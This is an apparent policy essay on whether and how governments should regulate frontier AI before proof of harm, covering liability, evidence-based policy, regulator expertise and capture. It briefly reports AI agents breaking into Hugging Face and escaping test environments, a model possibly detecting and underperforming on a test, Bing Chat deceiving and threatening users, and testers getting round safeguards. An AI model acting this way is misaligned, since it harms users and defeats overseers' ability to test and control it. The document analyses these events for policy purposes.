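Skeptics can fairly stress that no AI system is known to have caused an event with mass casualties, but the four years since ChatGPT's release are a short record. Even if the chance of such an event had been 10% every year, the chance of four years without one would have been 0.9^4, or about 66%. And for most of that time, no model could have done what OpenAI's agents did in July.

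## Should the law wait for proof of harm?

The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can do things their developers never intended, but don't prove that a disaster is coming. Legislators therefore have to act on incomplete evidence or wait for more. Scholars of technology policy described this problem long before chatbots existed.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar at Aston University, described the dilemma of control in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. The writer Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes him as saying, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the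 time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

A technology becomes harder to control as people build their lives and businesses around it, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. A city that has spread out around the car can't easily do without it, and companies that sell cars will fight attempts to restrict them. Supporters of early regulation often cite Collingridge's dilemma, but it equally supports the argument that governments don't yet know enough to act.

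Taken strictly, the dilemma implies that no technology can be controlled, which is plainly false. Edward Parson, a law professor at UCLA, reviewed forty years of attempts to control technology in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Governments did well against pollution whose chemistry they already understood, even when the technology that produced it was new. They let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up later, which was good enough because the damage was mostly gradual. They also did well with aviation and nuclear power, where they knew less about how accidents would happen but only had to control a limited number of facilities run by competent organizations.

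Parson lists AI among the hard cases because the word covers so many activities that a rule aimed at "AI" is likely to restrict the wrong ones. But a government that wanted to control frontier models could find their developers easily, as it could with reactors, because only a few companies can train these models and they need very large data centers to do it. That advantage will shrink as open-weight models catch up.

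### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, popularized the phrase "permissionless innovation" with a 2014 book of that title. He and Andrea O'Sullivan applied the idea to AI in *Counterpoint*, a 2018 essay in Communications of the ACM. They argue that caution also has victims, but they go unseen. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, newspapers will report the deaths, but people who die waiting for a good drug may never learn that it could have saved them. O'Sullivan and Thierer blame up to 15,000 deaths on the FDA's slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug.

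Their main example is the driverless car. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and the essay cites an estimate that driverless cars could cut road deaths by up to 90%. It also cites a model in which a regulatory delay of 5% causes 15,500 extra deaths and a delay of 25% causes 112,400. These figures assume that the cars would be much safer than human drivers, which is what a regulator would be trying to find out. If early versions were worse, releasing them sooner would cause more deaths, and a bad crash could delay the better ones. Uber stopped its road tests for months after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Still, the basic point applies to AI. If a rule delays a new medicine that a model could help find, the patients who need it are unlikely to know.

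Early rules can also preserve early mistakes. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that detailed mandates for a new technology may lock the first assumptions about it into law. The European Union nearly did this. The first draft of its AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their uses and set no separate duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add provisions for such models before passing the Act. If they had passed it sooner, it would have lacked those provisions. Correcting such a law can take years. Dickinson notes that the procedures for changing a US federal rule have become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid using them.

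O'Sullivan and Thierer contrast permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle, the view that serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved it. Under a strong version of the principle, nobody may use a new technology until its developer shows it is safe. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, a report for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, agrees with the law professor Cass Sunstein that the principle gives no guidance, because restrictions carry risks of their own. His example is golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, though early varieties also had disappointing yields.

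A weaker version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when the environment faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein's objection is weak against this version, because a measure that does more harm than good isn't cost-effective.

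Advocates of waiting accept something close to this weaker version. O'Sullivan and Thierer make an exception for "killer robots" and other existential threats. Broughel thinks strict controls can make sense against dangers that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as software that makes it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. So they disagree with supporters of regulation largely about how likely such dangers are and who has the burden of proof.

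### Does existing law already cover AI?

Waiting is safer if the law can deal with harm when it occurs. Dickinson argues that it can, because tort, contract, fraud and criminal law already apply to AI. Robbers commit the same wrong whether they use a sword or a 3D-printed gun, and fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. He would mostly leave judges to work out the details case by case, and he thinks legal change should be "rare, modest, and general".

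Defamation by a chatbot is a good test because nobody had it in mind when defamation law developed. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Meta's Llama falsely stated that the activist Robby Starbuck had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Dickinson points out that the law has never required a human author, only a defendant who published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, usually through carelessness. In 1983 a Georgia appeals court applied libel law to a phone company that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear," as "Get it in rear." By the same reasoning, AI developers are liable if they design a model badly, or if they learn of a false statement and keep publishing it.

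Plaintiffs have had little success in court. Hood never went to trial, and Starbuck settled with Meta. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could show neither fault nor damage. The case still supports Dickinson, because the judge could decide it under existing law. Liability after harm suits this kind of injury because the victim knows who caused it and the developer can afford to pay.

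Physical accidents can be harder, because nobody may be able to say what went wrong inside the system. Dickinson lists several tools that judges could use, such as holding developers liable without proof of fault, or presuming carelessness when that kind of accident doesn't normally happen without it. When some Toyotas suddenly accelerated by themselves, a federal court let a case go ahead although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software bug. These tools would give developers very different reasons to be careful, so existing law is adequate only if judges choose well among them.

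Courts also can't help victims if legislators have blocked their lawsuits. O'Sullivan and Thierer want courts to discipline careless companies, but they also want to "retain and expand" the immunities that protect online intermediaries from liability for what other people do with their services. A government that did both might leave some victims with nobody to sue.

Liability works much less well against a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its model has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A $2 billion precaution would cut the chance to 1%. On average it would save the public $10 billion, which is 1% of $1 trillion, so the developer ought to pay for it. But the developer can't lose more than $100 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only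 $1 billion, and a company that thinks only about lawsuits won't take it.

Developers have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and their own survival. But their shareholders can lose only what they have invested, while keeping the profits if nothing goes wrong. A court might also blame the terrorist who misused a model rather than the developer, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no courts to hear the case.

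Compulsory insurance would help a little. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear plants to carry insurance and to pay into a shared fund after a serious accident. It also caps the industry's liability, now at about $16 billion, because companies had been unwilling to build reactors without a cap. The government doesn't rely on that money alone to make reactors safe; it also licenses and inspects them. Requiring AI developers to buy insurance would itself be a form of regulation before harm occurs.

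Another gap is that nobody has much reason to sue over a near miss, even though it may be the best warning of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did little lasting damage at Hugging Face, so even a successful lawsuit would probably have cost OpenAI little.

### Reasons to act before there is proof

Compensation can partly make up for a damaged reputation or a wrecked car, but it can't bring back the dead. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone either, even if someone later discovers that the model is dangerous. For harms like these, penalties are useful mainly because they may deter other developers.

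The second reason is that AI can become entrenched. A hospital or bank will find it hard to give up an AI system after dismissing the people who used to do the work. As the industry grows, rules that would have been a nuisance when it was small become a threat to millions of shareholders.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that waits for evidence may never get it, because AI companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. OpenAI has been more open about the break-in at Hugging Face, though Hugging Face had disclosed the attack first.

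Companies may even avoid writing dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning engineers that an email about a possible design flaw could later help an opposing lawyer. This is a problem for proposals to rely on liability alone, because fear of lawsuits is one reason evidence goes unrecorded. A duty to document and report risks would remove the advantage of staying silent.

### Evidence-based policy and its critics

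Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" became prominent in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Stanford computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Arvind Narayanan, argued in an article that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

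Casper and colleagues accept that evidence matters, but they think the standard of proof can be too high. They compare the AI debate with campaigns by tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used real scientific uncertainty to delay action for decades. They also think the available evidence is biased, because some harms are harder to measure than others and AI companies pay for much of the research. A good record can also mislead people, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had nine successful launches before it broke apart on its tenth.

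They also complain that Bommasani's article did not disclose the ties that five of its 17 authors had to technology companies. The article later gained a note that some affiliations were missing, but it still did not list them. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong.

Their reply distinguishes two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation limits how they do it, like a required nutrition label. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process regulation now, since such rules produce information. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. When they checked seven jurisdictions in February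 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15, a government AI institute.

Bommasani's group has since moved closer to this position. In July 2025 its members, with three new co-authors, acknowledged that companies had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose more about safety, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats.

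Newsom also shifted his position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of scholars to advise him, counted simulations and adversarial tests as evidence alongside observed harm. Three months later, he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure and reporting.

The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. Bommasani's group warns against using computing power alone to decide which developers have duties, because it is a poor measure of danger. Casper and colleagues agree that it is a poor measure but think this hardly matters for a duty to register, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork.

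They probably worry too little about costs. Their list includes independent risk assessments, which take far more work than registration, and Broughel shares the industry's worry about audits and trade secrets. The paperwork can also become pointless. Parson finds that environmental impact assessments, which governments introduced to guide decisions in advance, have often become largely procedural. A reporting requirement is useful only if someone competent reads the reports and can act on them.

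### When does an early rule pay?

A simple calculation can combine the arguments on both sides. Suppose a legislature can adopt a rule now or reconsider it in two years. Over those two years, the rule would cost *C* in compliance work and lost products. AI has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L* in that time, or of making that loss unavoidable, and the rule would prevent a share *e* of the loss. If the legislature acts now, it also gives up *V*, the value of keeping its options open until it knows more. *V* is large if the rule would be hard to repeal or if companies would redesign their products around a mistaken rule.

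On average the rule prevents a loss of *p* × *e* × *L*, at a total cost of *C* + *V*. It therefore pays if

*p* > (*C* + *V*) / (*eL*)

If *C* is $10 billion, *V* is $5 billion, *e* is 0.3 and *L* is $1,000 billion, the right-hand side is 15/300, or 5%, and the rule is worth adopting when the probability of the loss is above that.

If a rule adopted in two years could prevent the loss just as well, the loss is no reason to act now and shouldn't count toward *p*. So when opponents assume there will still be time to act, they are in effect claiming that *p* is very small for the moment. Entrenchment and irreversible harm are reasons to think it is larger.

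The table applies the formula to some other rules, with *L* still at $1,000 billion. The numbers are invented.

| Rule | *C* ($ billion) | *V* ($ billion) | *e* | Pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original rule | 10 | 5 | 0.3 | 5% |
| The same rule, but easier to repeal | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| A reporting duty | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 2% |
| A reporting duty that hardly works | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 5% |
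| A long pause | 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 20% |

The reporting duty prevents much less harm than the original rule, but it needs a lower probability to be worthwhile because it is cheap and easy to undo. A duty that is just as cheap but hardly works can still need a probability of 5%. The legislature may also learn more from a good reporting duty than from waiting, which makes *V* negative. If that knowledge is worth $0.5 billion, the threshold falls from 2% to 1%.

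Nobody can measure *p*, so a legislature can't decide by the formula alone. But it can use the threshold to work out what it would have to believe to reject a rule. It could reject the pause if it believed the probability was below 20%, but to reject the reporting duty it would have to believe the probability was below 2%, which is a much bolder claim about a danger that people understand so poorly.

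### Pascal's mugging

Alarmingly, the formula seems to justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. If *L* is a thousand times larger, the original rule is justified at a probability of 1 in 20,000. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero is enough to justify the rule.

Broughel calls the argument that reducing even the most remote chance of extinction is worth any sacrifice "Pascal's mugging", after a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always promise a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the wallet. Broughel would ask people who make the extinction argument for empirical evidence that the problem exists and proof that their solution works.

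This is a good objection to anyone who relies on a tiny probability, but few supporters of AI regulation do. The median survey estimates of extinction ranged from about 0.4% to 5%. They are poor evidence, but they are far higher than the odds that a mugger will keep his promise. Broughel himself allows that there may be good reasons to spend heavily on preventing a danger if it meets his demand for evidence.

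It is fair to demand proof of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as agents breaking out of their test environments, but unreasonable to demand proof of the catastrophe itself, because nobody could provide it in time.

An enormous possible loss doesn't automatically favor regulation, either. Broughel argues that a pause might help North Korea or criminal groups get ahead with dangerous AI. If he is right, *e* is negative, and a larger *L* only makes the pause worse. When *L* is enormous, *C* and *V* hardly matter, and the dispute is about which policy lowers the risk. Governments can also rank policies without knowing *L*, by how much each lowers the risk per dollar. Broughel recommends this method for existential risks.

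Broughel favors resilience by default, by which he means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever happens. He lists eight scenarios for advanced AI and finds resilience the better choice in four and prevention clearly better in none. But in two of those four there is no dangerous AI, and in the other two no policy could achieve the desired result. His count therefore doesn't show that resilience is better when AI is dangerous and policy could prevent the harm.

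People can also use Pascal's mugging to argue against regulation. Someone who imagines AI curing every disease could argue that even a week's delay is intolerable.

### Rules that can change

As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge thought that people should prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply, and should keep several options open. He didn't recommend banning new technology or simply waiting to see what happened. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure, because mistakes in them were expensive to undo. Large AI data centers fit this description well. He was writing about choosing technologies, but his advice is just as useful for choosing laws.

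Disclosure duties follow it closely, since a legislature can repeal them and companies lose little if they prove unnecessary. But a company can disclose a danger and still carry on. California partly addresses this by making large developers liable for penalties of up to $1 million if they break their own published safety frameworks.

A legislature can also decide now how it will respond if a specific event occurs. For example, a law could require outside testing today, and require licenses once testers find that a model helps untrained people complete the laboratory tasks that nearly all the novices failed in 2025. Bommasani's group suggested a similar plan in 2024, which would match policies to different conditions, though Casper and colleagues found the idea too vague to use. An automatic trigger lets politicians argue about the response while change is still easy, and commits the country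 to very little if the danger never appears.

A trigger can fail, however, if the danger takes a form that the test doesn't measure, or if a model detects the test and underperforms on it. The choice of trigger is also an early guess that somebody has to keep checking. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

An expiry date protects against a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, because the rule lapses unless legislators vote to keep it. The FRONTIER Act's block on state laws, for example, would expire after three years. But legislators often renew such measures routinely. Congress gave the Price-Anderson Act ten years in 1957 and has extended it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. An AI law may instead lapse, since a Congress that has struggled to pass one frontier safety law may also struggle to renew it. An expiry date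 therefore makes more sense for licensing, where keeping a bad rule would be expensive, than for incident reporting, where it would cost very little.

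## Do governments know enough to regulate AI?

A law with triggers and review dates works only if somebody in government can interpret a test result and notice when a definition is out of date. Opponents of regulation doubt that governments have such people. They make four claims that need separate answers: legislators don't understand AI, agencies can't hire the people who do, no central authority could gather all the facts it would need, and AI changes faster than officials can rewrite their rules.

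### What legislators know

At a Senate hearing in 2018, Orrin Hatch of Utah asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could survive if its users paid nothing. Zuckerberg replied that it ran ads, and people still cite the exchange as evidence that Congress is too ignorant to regulate technology companies.

Some legislators know far more than that. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science. Most of their colleagues will never understand how a language model works, but they don't understand jet engines or heart drugs either. They regulate those by writing a general duty into law and leaving the details to an agency. Jang argues that legislators can regulate who uses AI, and for what, without understanding the code. That argument is good for harms anyone can recognize, such as a wrongful arrest, but weaker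 for frontier models, because only specialists can judge how close a model is to causing a disaster.

Congress once employed its own technology specialists. Its Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, had a staff of about 200 and wrote about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The office cost a little over $20 million a year, so Congress could easily afford to bring it back.

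Studying a technology doesn't guarantee foresight, though. In 2018 a House of Lords committee heard evidence on AI, dismissed talk of superintelligence, and concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Britain then spent several years telling its existing regulators to handle AI with a light touch, until ChatGPT raised doubts that this was enough. The committee was wrong about how soon the risks of superintelligence would matter, but few AI researchers in 2018 expected ChatGPT so soon.

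### Can agencies hire experts?

Britain has made the most serious attempt to bring AI expertise into government. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, and its leaders include former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to do what some call a "tour of duty" in government.

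AI companies pay far more than governments do. In 2025 Anthropic advertised jobs for research engineers at $315,000 to $560,000, not including shares, and Meta reportedly offered a few star researchers more than $100 million. No government can match that, but Britain has found that it doesn't need to, because some capable people will accept much less money for interesting work that they think is important.

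The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That figure is a maximum, since the 2026 spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives the center "up to" $10 million.

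| Body | Staff | Money | Typical pay | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | Up to £145,000 below senior leaders | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| US center (CAISSI) | Very small | Up to $10 million a year | Federal pay scales stop at about $197,000 for most scientists | None of its own; testing is voluntary |
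| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not working on frontier safety | About €46 million to set it up | Below €120,000 for most specialists on EU pay scales | Can demand information, evaluate models and fine developers |

In April the administration hired a director for the US center and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The center also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters'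 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others hoped the move would bring the center more influence and money.

Other parts of the government are short of staff too. When the administration proposed cutting another $707 million from the budget of the agency that protects federal networks and critical infrastructure from hackers, the agency already had nearly 1,000 fewer people than in January 2025, MeriTalk reported. Kratsios's office has a budget of $8 million a year, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026).

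Opponents are right that the US government has little capacity to judge frontier models now, but this is largely a choice. The American economy is nearly eight times the size of Britain's, so relative to its economy Britain spends about 60 times as much on this work. In October the British government promised its institute another £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state over how many years. Kratsios told Congress in January that the American center could "benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for more money for the center, which suggests that government testers can tell the company something useful.

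These agencies have shown they can do difficult technical work. British testers broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and have found serious gaps in every leading model they have tested. They published findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it. In 2025 the US center found a way to hijack OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and take control of whatever the agent could reach. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The EU AI Office oversaw a code of practice that most leading Western developers signed, but the office's enforcement powers are still new.

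The British institute has skilled testers, but it can't force a company to fix anything. Companies also don't tell the institute how they train their models, according to The New York Times. This summer, the institute failed to contain the agents in its own hacking tests.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

By the economist Friedrich Hayek's reasoning, better recruitment would not be enough. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", he argued that the facts needed to run an economy exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the minds of millions of people. If a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine. Prices let people act on facts that nobody has gathered in one place, and a central planner has no equally good substitute, a difficulty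 economists call the knowledge problem.

Dickinson applies the idea to AI. To write the best possible law on driverless cars, a legislature would need to understand sensors and software, which is hard enough. It would also need to know how people in each town treat traffic rules, how much risk each person will accept, and what the local roads and weather are like. Some of these facts don't exist until somebody has to decide. Dickinson says he didn't know how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house. More data and better computers therefore can't solve the problem, and a legislature that acts anyway would be basing the law on guesses.

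Dickinson's comparison with alcohol weakens his argument. After a century of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good for people, and he asks how legislators could hope to do better with generative AI. But governments don't need to settle that question to ban drunk driving or the sale of whiskey to children. The knowledge problem is a strong objection to a law that tries to find the ideal balance for everyone, but a much weaker one to a law that only tries to prevent a few very bad outcomes.

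Prices also leave out some of the facts that matter most here. The price of an AI subscription reflects the cost of the developer's electricity but not the damage done when the developer's agents break into a stranger's servers. Hayek accepted this kind of exception, writing in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a competitive economy was compatible with bans on certain poisons and with rules on working hours and sanitation.

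A few companies hold the test results, incident logs and records of computing power for frontier models, mostly in writing, and a reporting duty would only require them to send some of this to an official. Knowledge about uses is much more dispersed, and no one in Washington or Brussels can know how every school, clinic and small business will use a chatbot. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger against the EU's long list of "high-risk" uses than against its duties for the largest models.

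### Rules that go out of date

Technology often changes faster than the rules written for it, which scholars call the pacing problem. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office studied 16 major federal rules and found that agencies had taken an average of about four years to complete each one. At that pace, an agency that started a rule on the day ChatGPT came out would finish it in late 2026.

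Britain's AI Security Institute found that through most of 2025, the best open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and that more recent open models are only four to seven months behind. A list of dangerous skills that only closed models have may therefore be out of date within a year.

Dickinson offers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a warning. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to stop hackers from breaking into a few important computers, and later extended it to almost every computer connected to the internet. Once computers were common at work, some courts read the Act's ban on exceeding "authorized access" to cover employees who had merely broken their employer's rules on computer use. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for private reasons.

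One remedy is to write broad standards instead of precise rules. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. A standard goes out of date more slowly because somebody decides what it means in each case. Ritchie and colleagues want Britain to have a flexible regulator that enforces general principles for the most advanced AI. But people may not know what a standard requires. Montana told drivers in 1995 to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed in the daytime, and three years later its supreme court struck the law down as too vague.

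These complaints are in tension, because precise rules soon go out of date, while the broad standards that last longer need more skilled officials to apply them. Anyone who rejects both for these reasons has to explain who would do better. Dickinson would rely on judges, but they usually know less about AI than a specialist agency does, and they normally act only after harm has occurred.

### Does expertise have to come first?

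The history of the FDA suggests that an agency can learn after it gains authority. Under the 1938 drug law, a manufacturer could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey received the thalidomide application in September 1960, soon after she joined the agency. Seven full-time and four part-time doctors then reviewed new drugs for the whole country. Kelsey had no proof that thalidomide harmed unborn children, but each time she asked for more evidence, the 60 days started again.

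In 1962 Congress required proof that drugs were effective, before the FDA had enough people to evaluate the evidence. The agency also had to check thousands of drugs already on sale, so in 1966 it turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of outside experts. In 1970 the FDA defined what counted as an adequate trial. From 1992 it charged manufacturers fees, which paid for hundreds of new reviewers and shortened the wait for a decision.

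At each stage the law made the manufacturer produce the evidence, and the FDA only had to judge it, which takes much less knowledge than finding the dangers itself. AI regulators could use the same method, but they would have less time to learn, since the FDA had decades and a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. AI researchers also have no test that they trust as much as the controlled clinical trial used in medicine.

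The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when an expert agency hands over too much of its work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never employed enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it has long authorized manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking for it. Boeing began managing its own authorized employees in 2009. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It later made the software much more powerful, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

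The employees who did the checking worked for the company whose schedule depended on the result. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more say over which employees could do this work and forbade companies to interfere with them.

Delegation had a good record before the 737 MAX. American airlines had become very safe under it, and the FAA would need a far larger staff without it. But the FAA failed to keep enough control over a system that could crash the plane. An AI agency with ten testers would depend far more on developers than the FAA did on Boeing, and it might not know which of the developers' results to doubt.

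### Regulatory capture

Dependence of this kind also makes regulatory capture more likely. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the classic argument about capture, the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A company may gain or lose millions from a rule that costs each voter a few cents, so the company hires lobbyists while most voters never hear about it. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where many farmers owned trucks and lower where trucks threatened the railroads' business.

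Carvão and colleagues mention ways companies can capture a regulator without bribery, including unequal expertise, the power to set the agenda, and "revolving doors", through which people move between an agency and the companies it oversees. Dickinson describes how capture happened with California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy real estate developer had threatened to put strict privacy rules to a public vote, so legislators hurriedly passed their own version, which included some language from industry lobbyists. Companies then advised the new privacy agency on what the law meant and hired former officials to run their compliance departments. Dickinson accepts that the law still expanded users' rights, so the capture was only partial.

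The British institute has some of the same weaknesses. It hires from the companies whose models it tests, and it can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. It takes precautions, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his shares in Anthropic after joining, at great cost to himself. But Britain's planned AI biosecurity laboratory will accept up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and relying on this gift may make it awkward for the laboratory to criticize them.

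AI companies and investors are also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that can raise unlimited money, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Most of its early money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. The group wants one light national framework in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These are early commitments, not final totals for the year, but the opponents of strict rules have committed more than nine times as much as Anthropic.

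This spending complicates the argument from capture. Sam Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, and critics suspected that he wanted to shut out competitors. Yet most of the industry's known election money in early 2026 went to fighting rules. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry weakens regulation instead of using it against rivals. Stigler's theory explains why organized companies get the policies they want, but not whether they will want more regulation or less. Legislators who reject a rule because the industry paid for their campaigns have also been captured.

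### Do the companies know enough?

Dickinson warns against comparing a real market with an ideal government, which the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana" approach. The warning also applies to comparing a real agency with an ideal company.

AI companies can hire experts, and they can change a safety policy much faster than an agency can change a rule. But they may use that speed to weaken their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Jang also points out that without regulation, companies will adopt different standards, and a careful company can lose customers to a cheaper, less careful one.

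Companies face the knowledge problem too. They can't foresee every use of their models, and they know little about the people a mistake might harm. They don't always know what is happening in their own laboratories. OpenAI had excellent experts and complete access to its systems, yet it didn't notice for days that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

A company also has a milder version of the capture problem, because its safety staff report to executives who gain from an early release. The argument from expertise correctly assumes that developers know more than governments. It also assumes that developers have enough reason to act on what they know, which is much harder to defend after the summer of 2026.

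### Rules that need less government knowledge

Disclosure rules require the least expertise from regulators. An official can check whether a company has published a safety plan without knowing how to write one, and academics, journalists and rival companies can then look for its faults. Checking whether the company has followed the plan is harder, because someone needs access to the company's internal operations.

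External auditors could do this, but it matters a great deal who pays them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

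The White House Accord lets AI companies hire their own auditors, an arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat. A government could fix this without learning much about AI, by assigning the auditors and having someone repeat part of their work. A harder problem is that AI auditors have no agreed measure of how safe a model is, whereas pollution inspectors had a legal limit and an instrument to check compliance with it.

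*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a more ambitious scheme. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate for a given type of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. They could pay market salaries and update their rules quickly, and officials would only need to judge whether they achieved the outcomes.

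This would help with recruitment and with outdated rules. It would do less to prevent capture, because developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate risky mortgage investments and they gave many of these the highest grade. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to revoke the license of any regulator that performs badly. That works for frequent accidents, which officials can count. But when the aim is to prevent even one catastrophe, a bad regulator may have the same record as a good one until the catastrophe happens.

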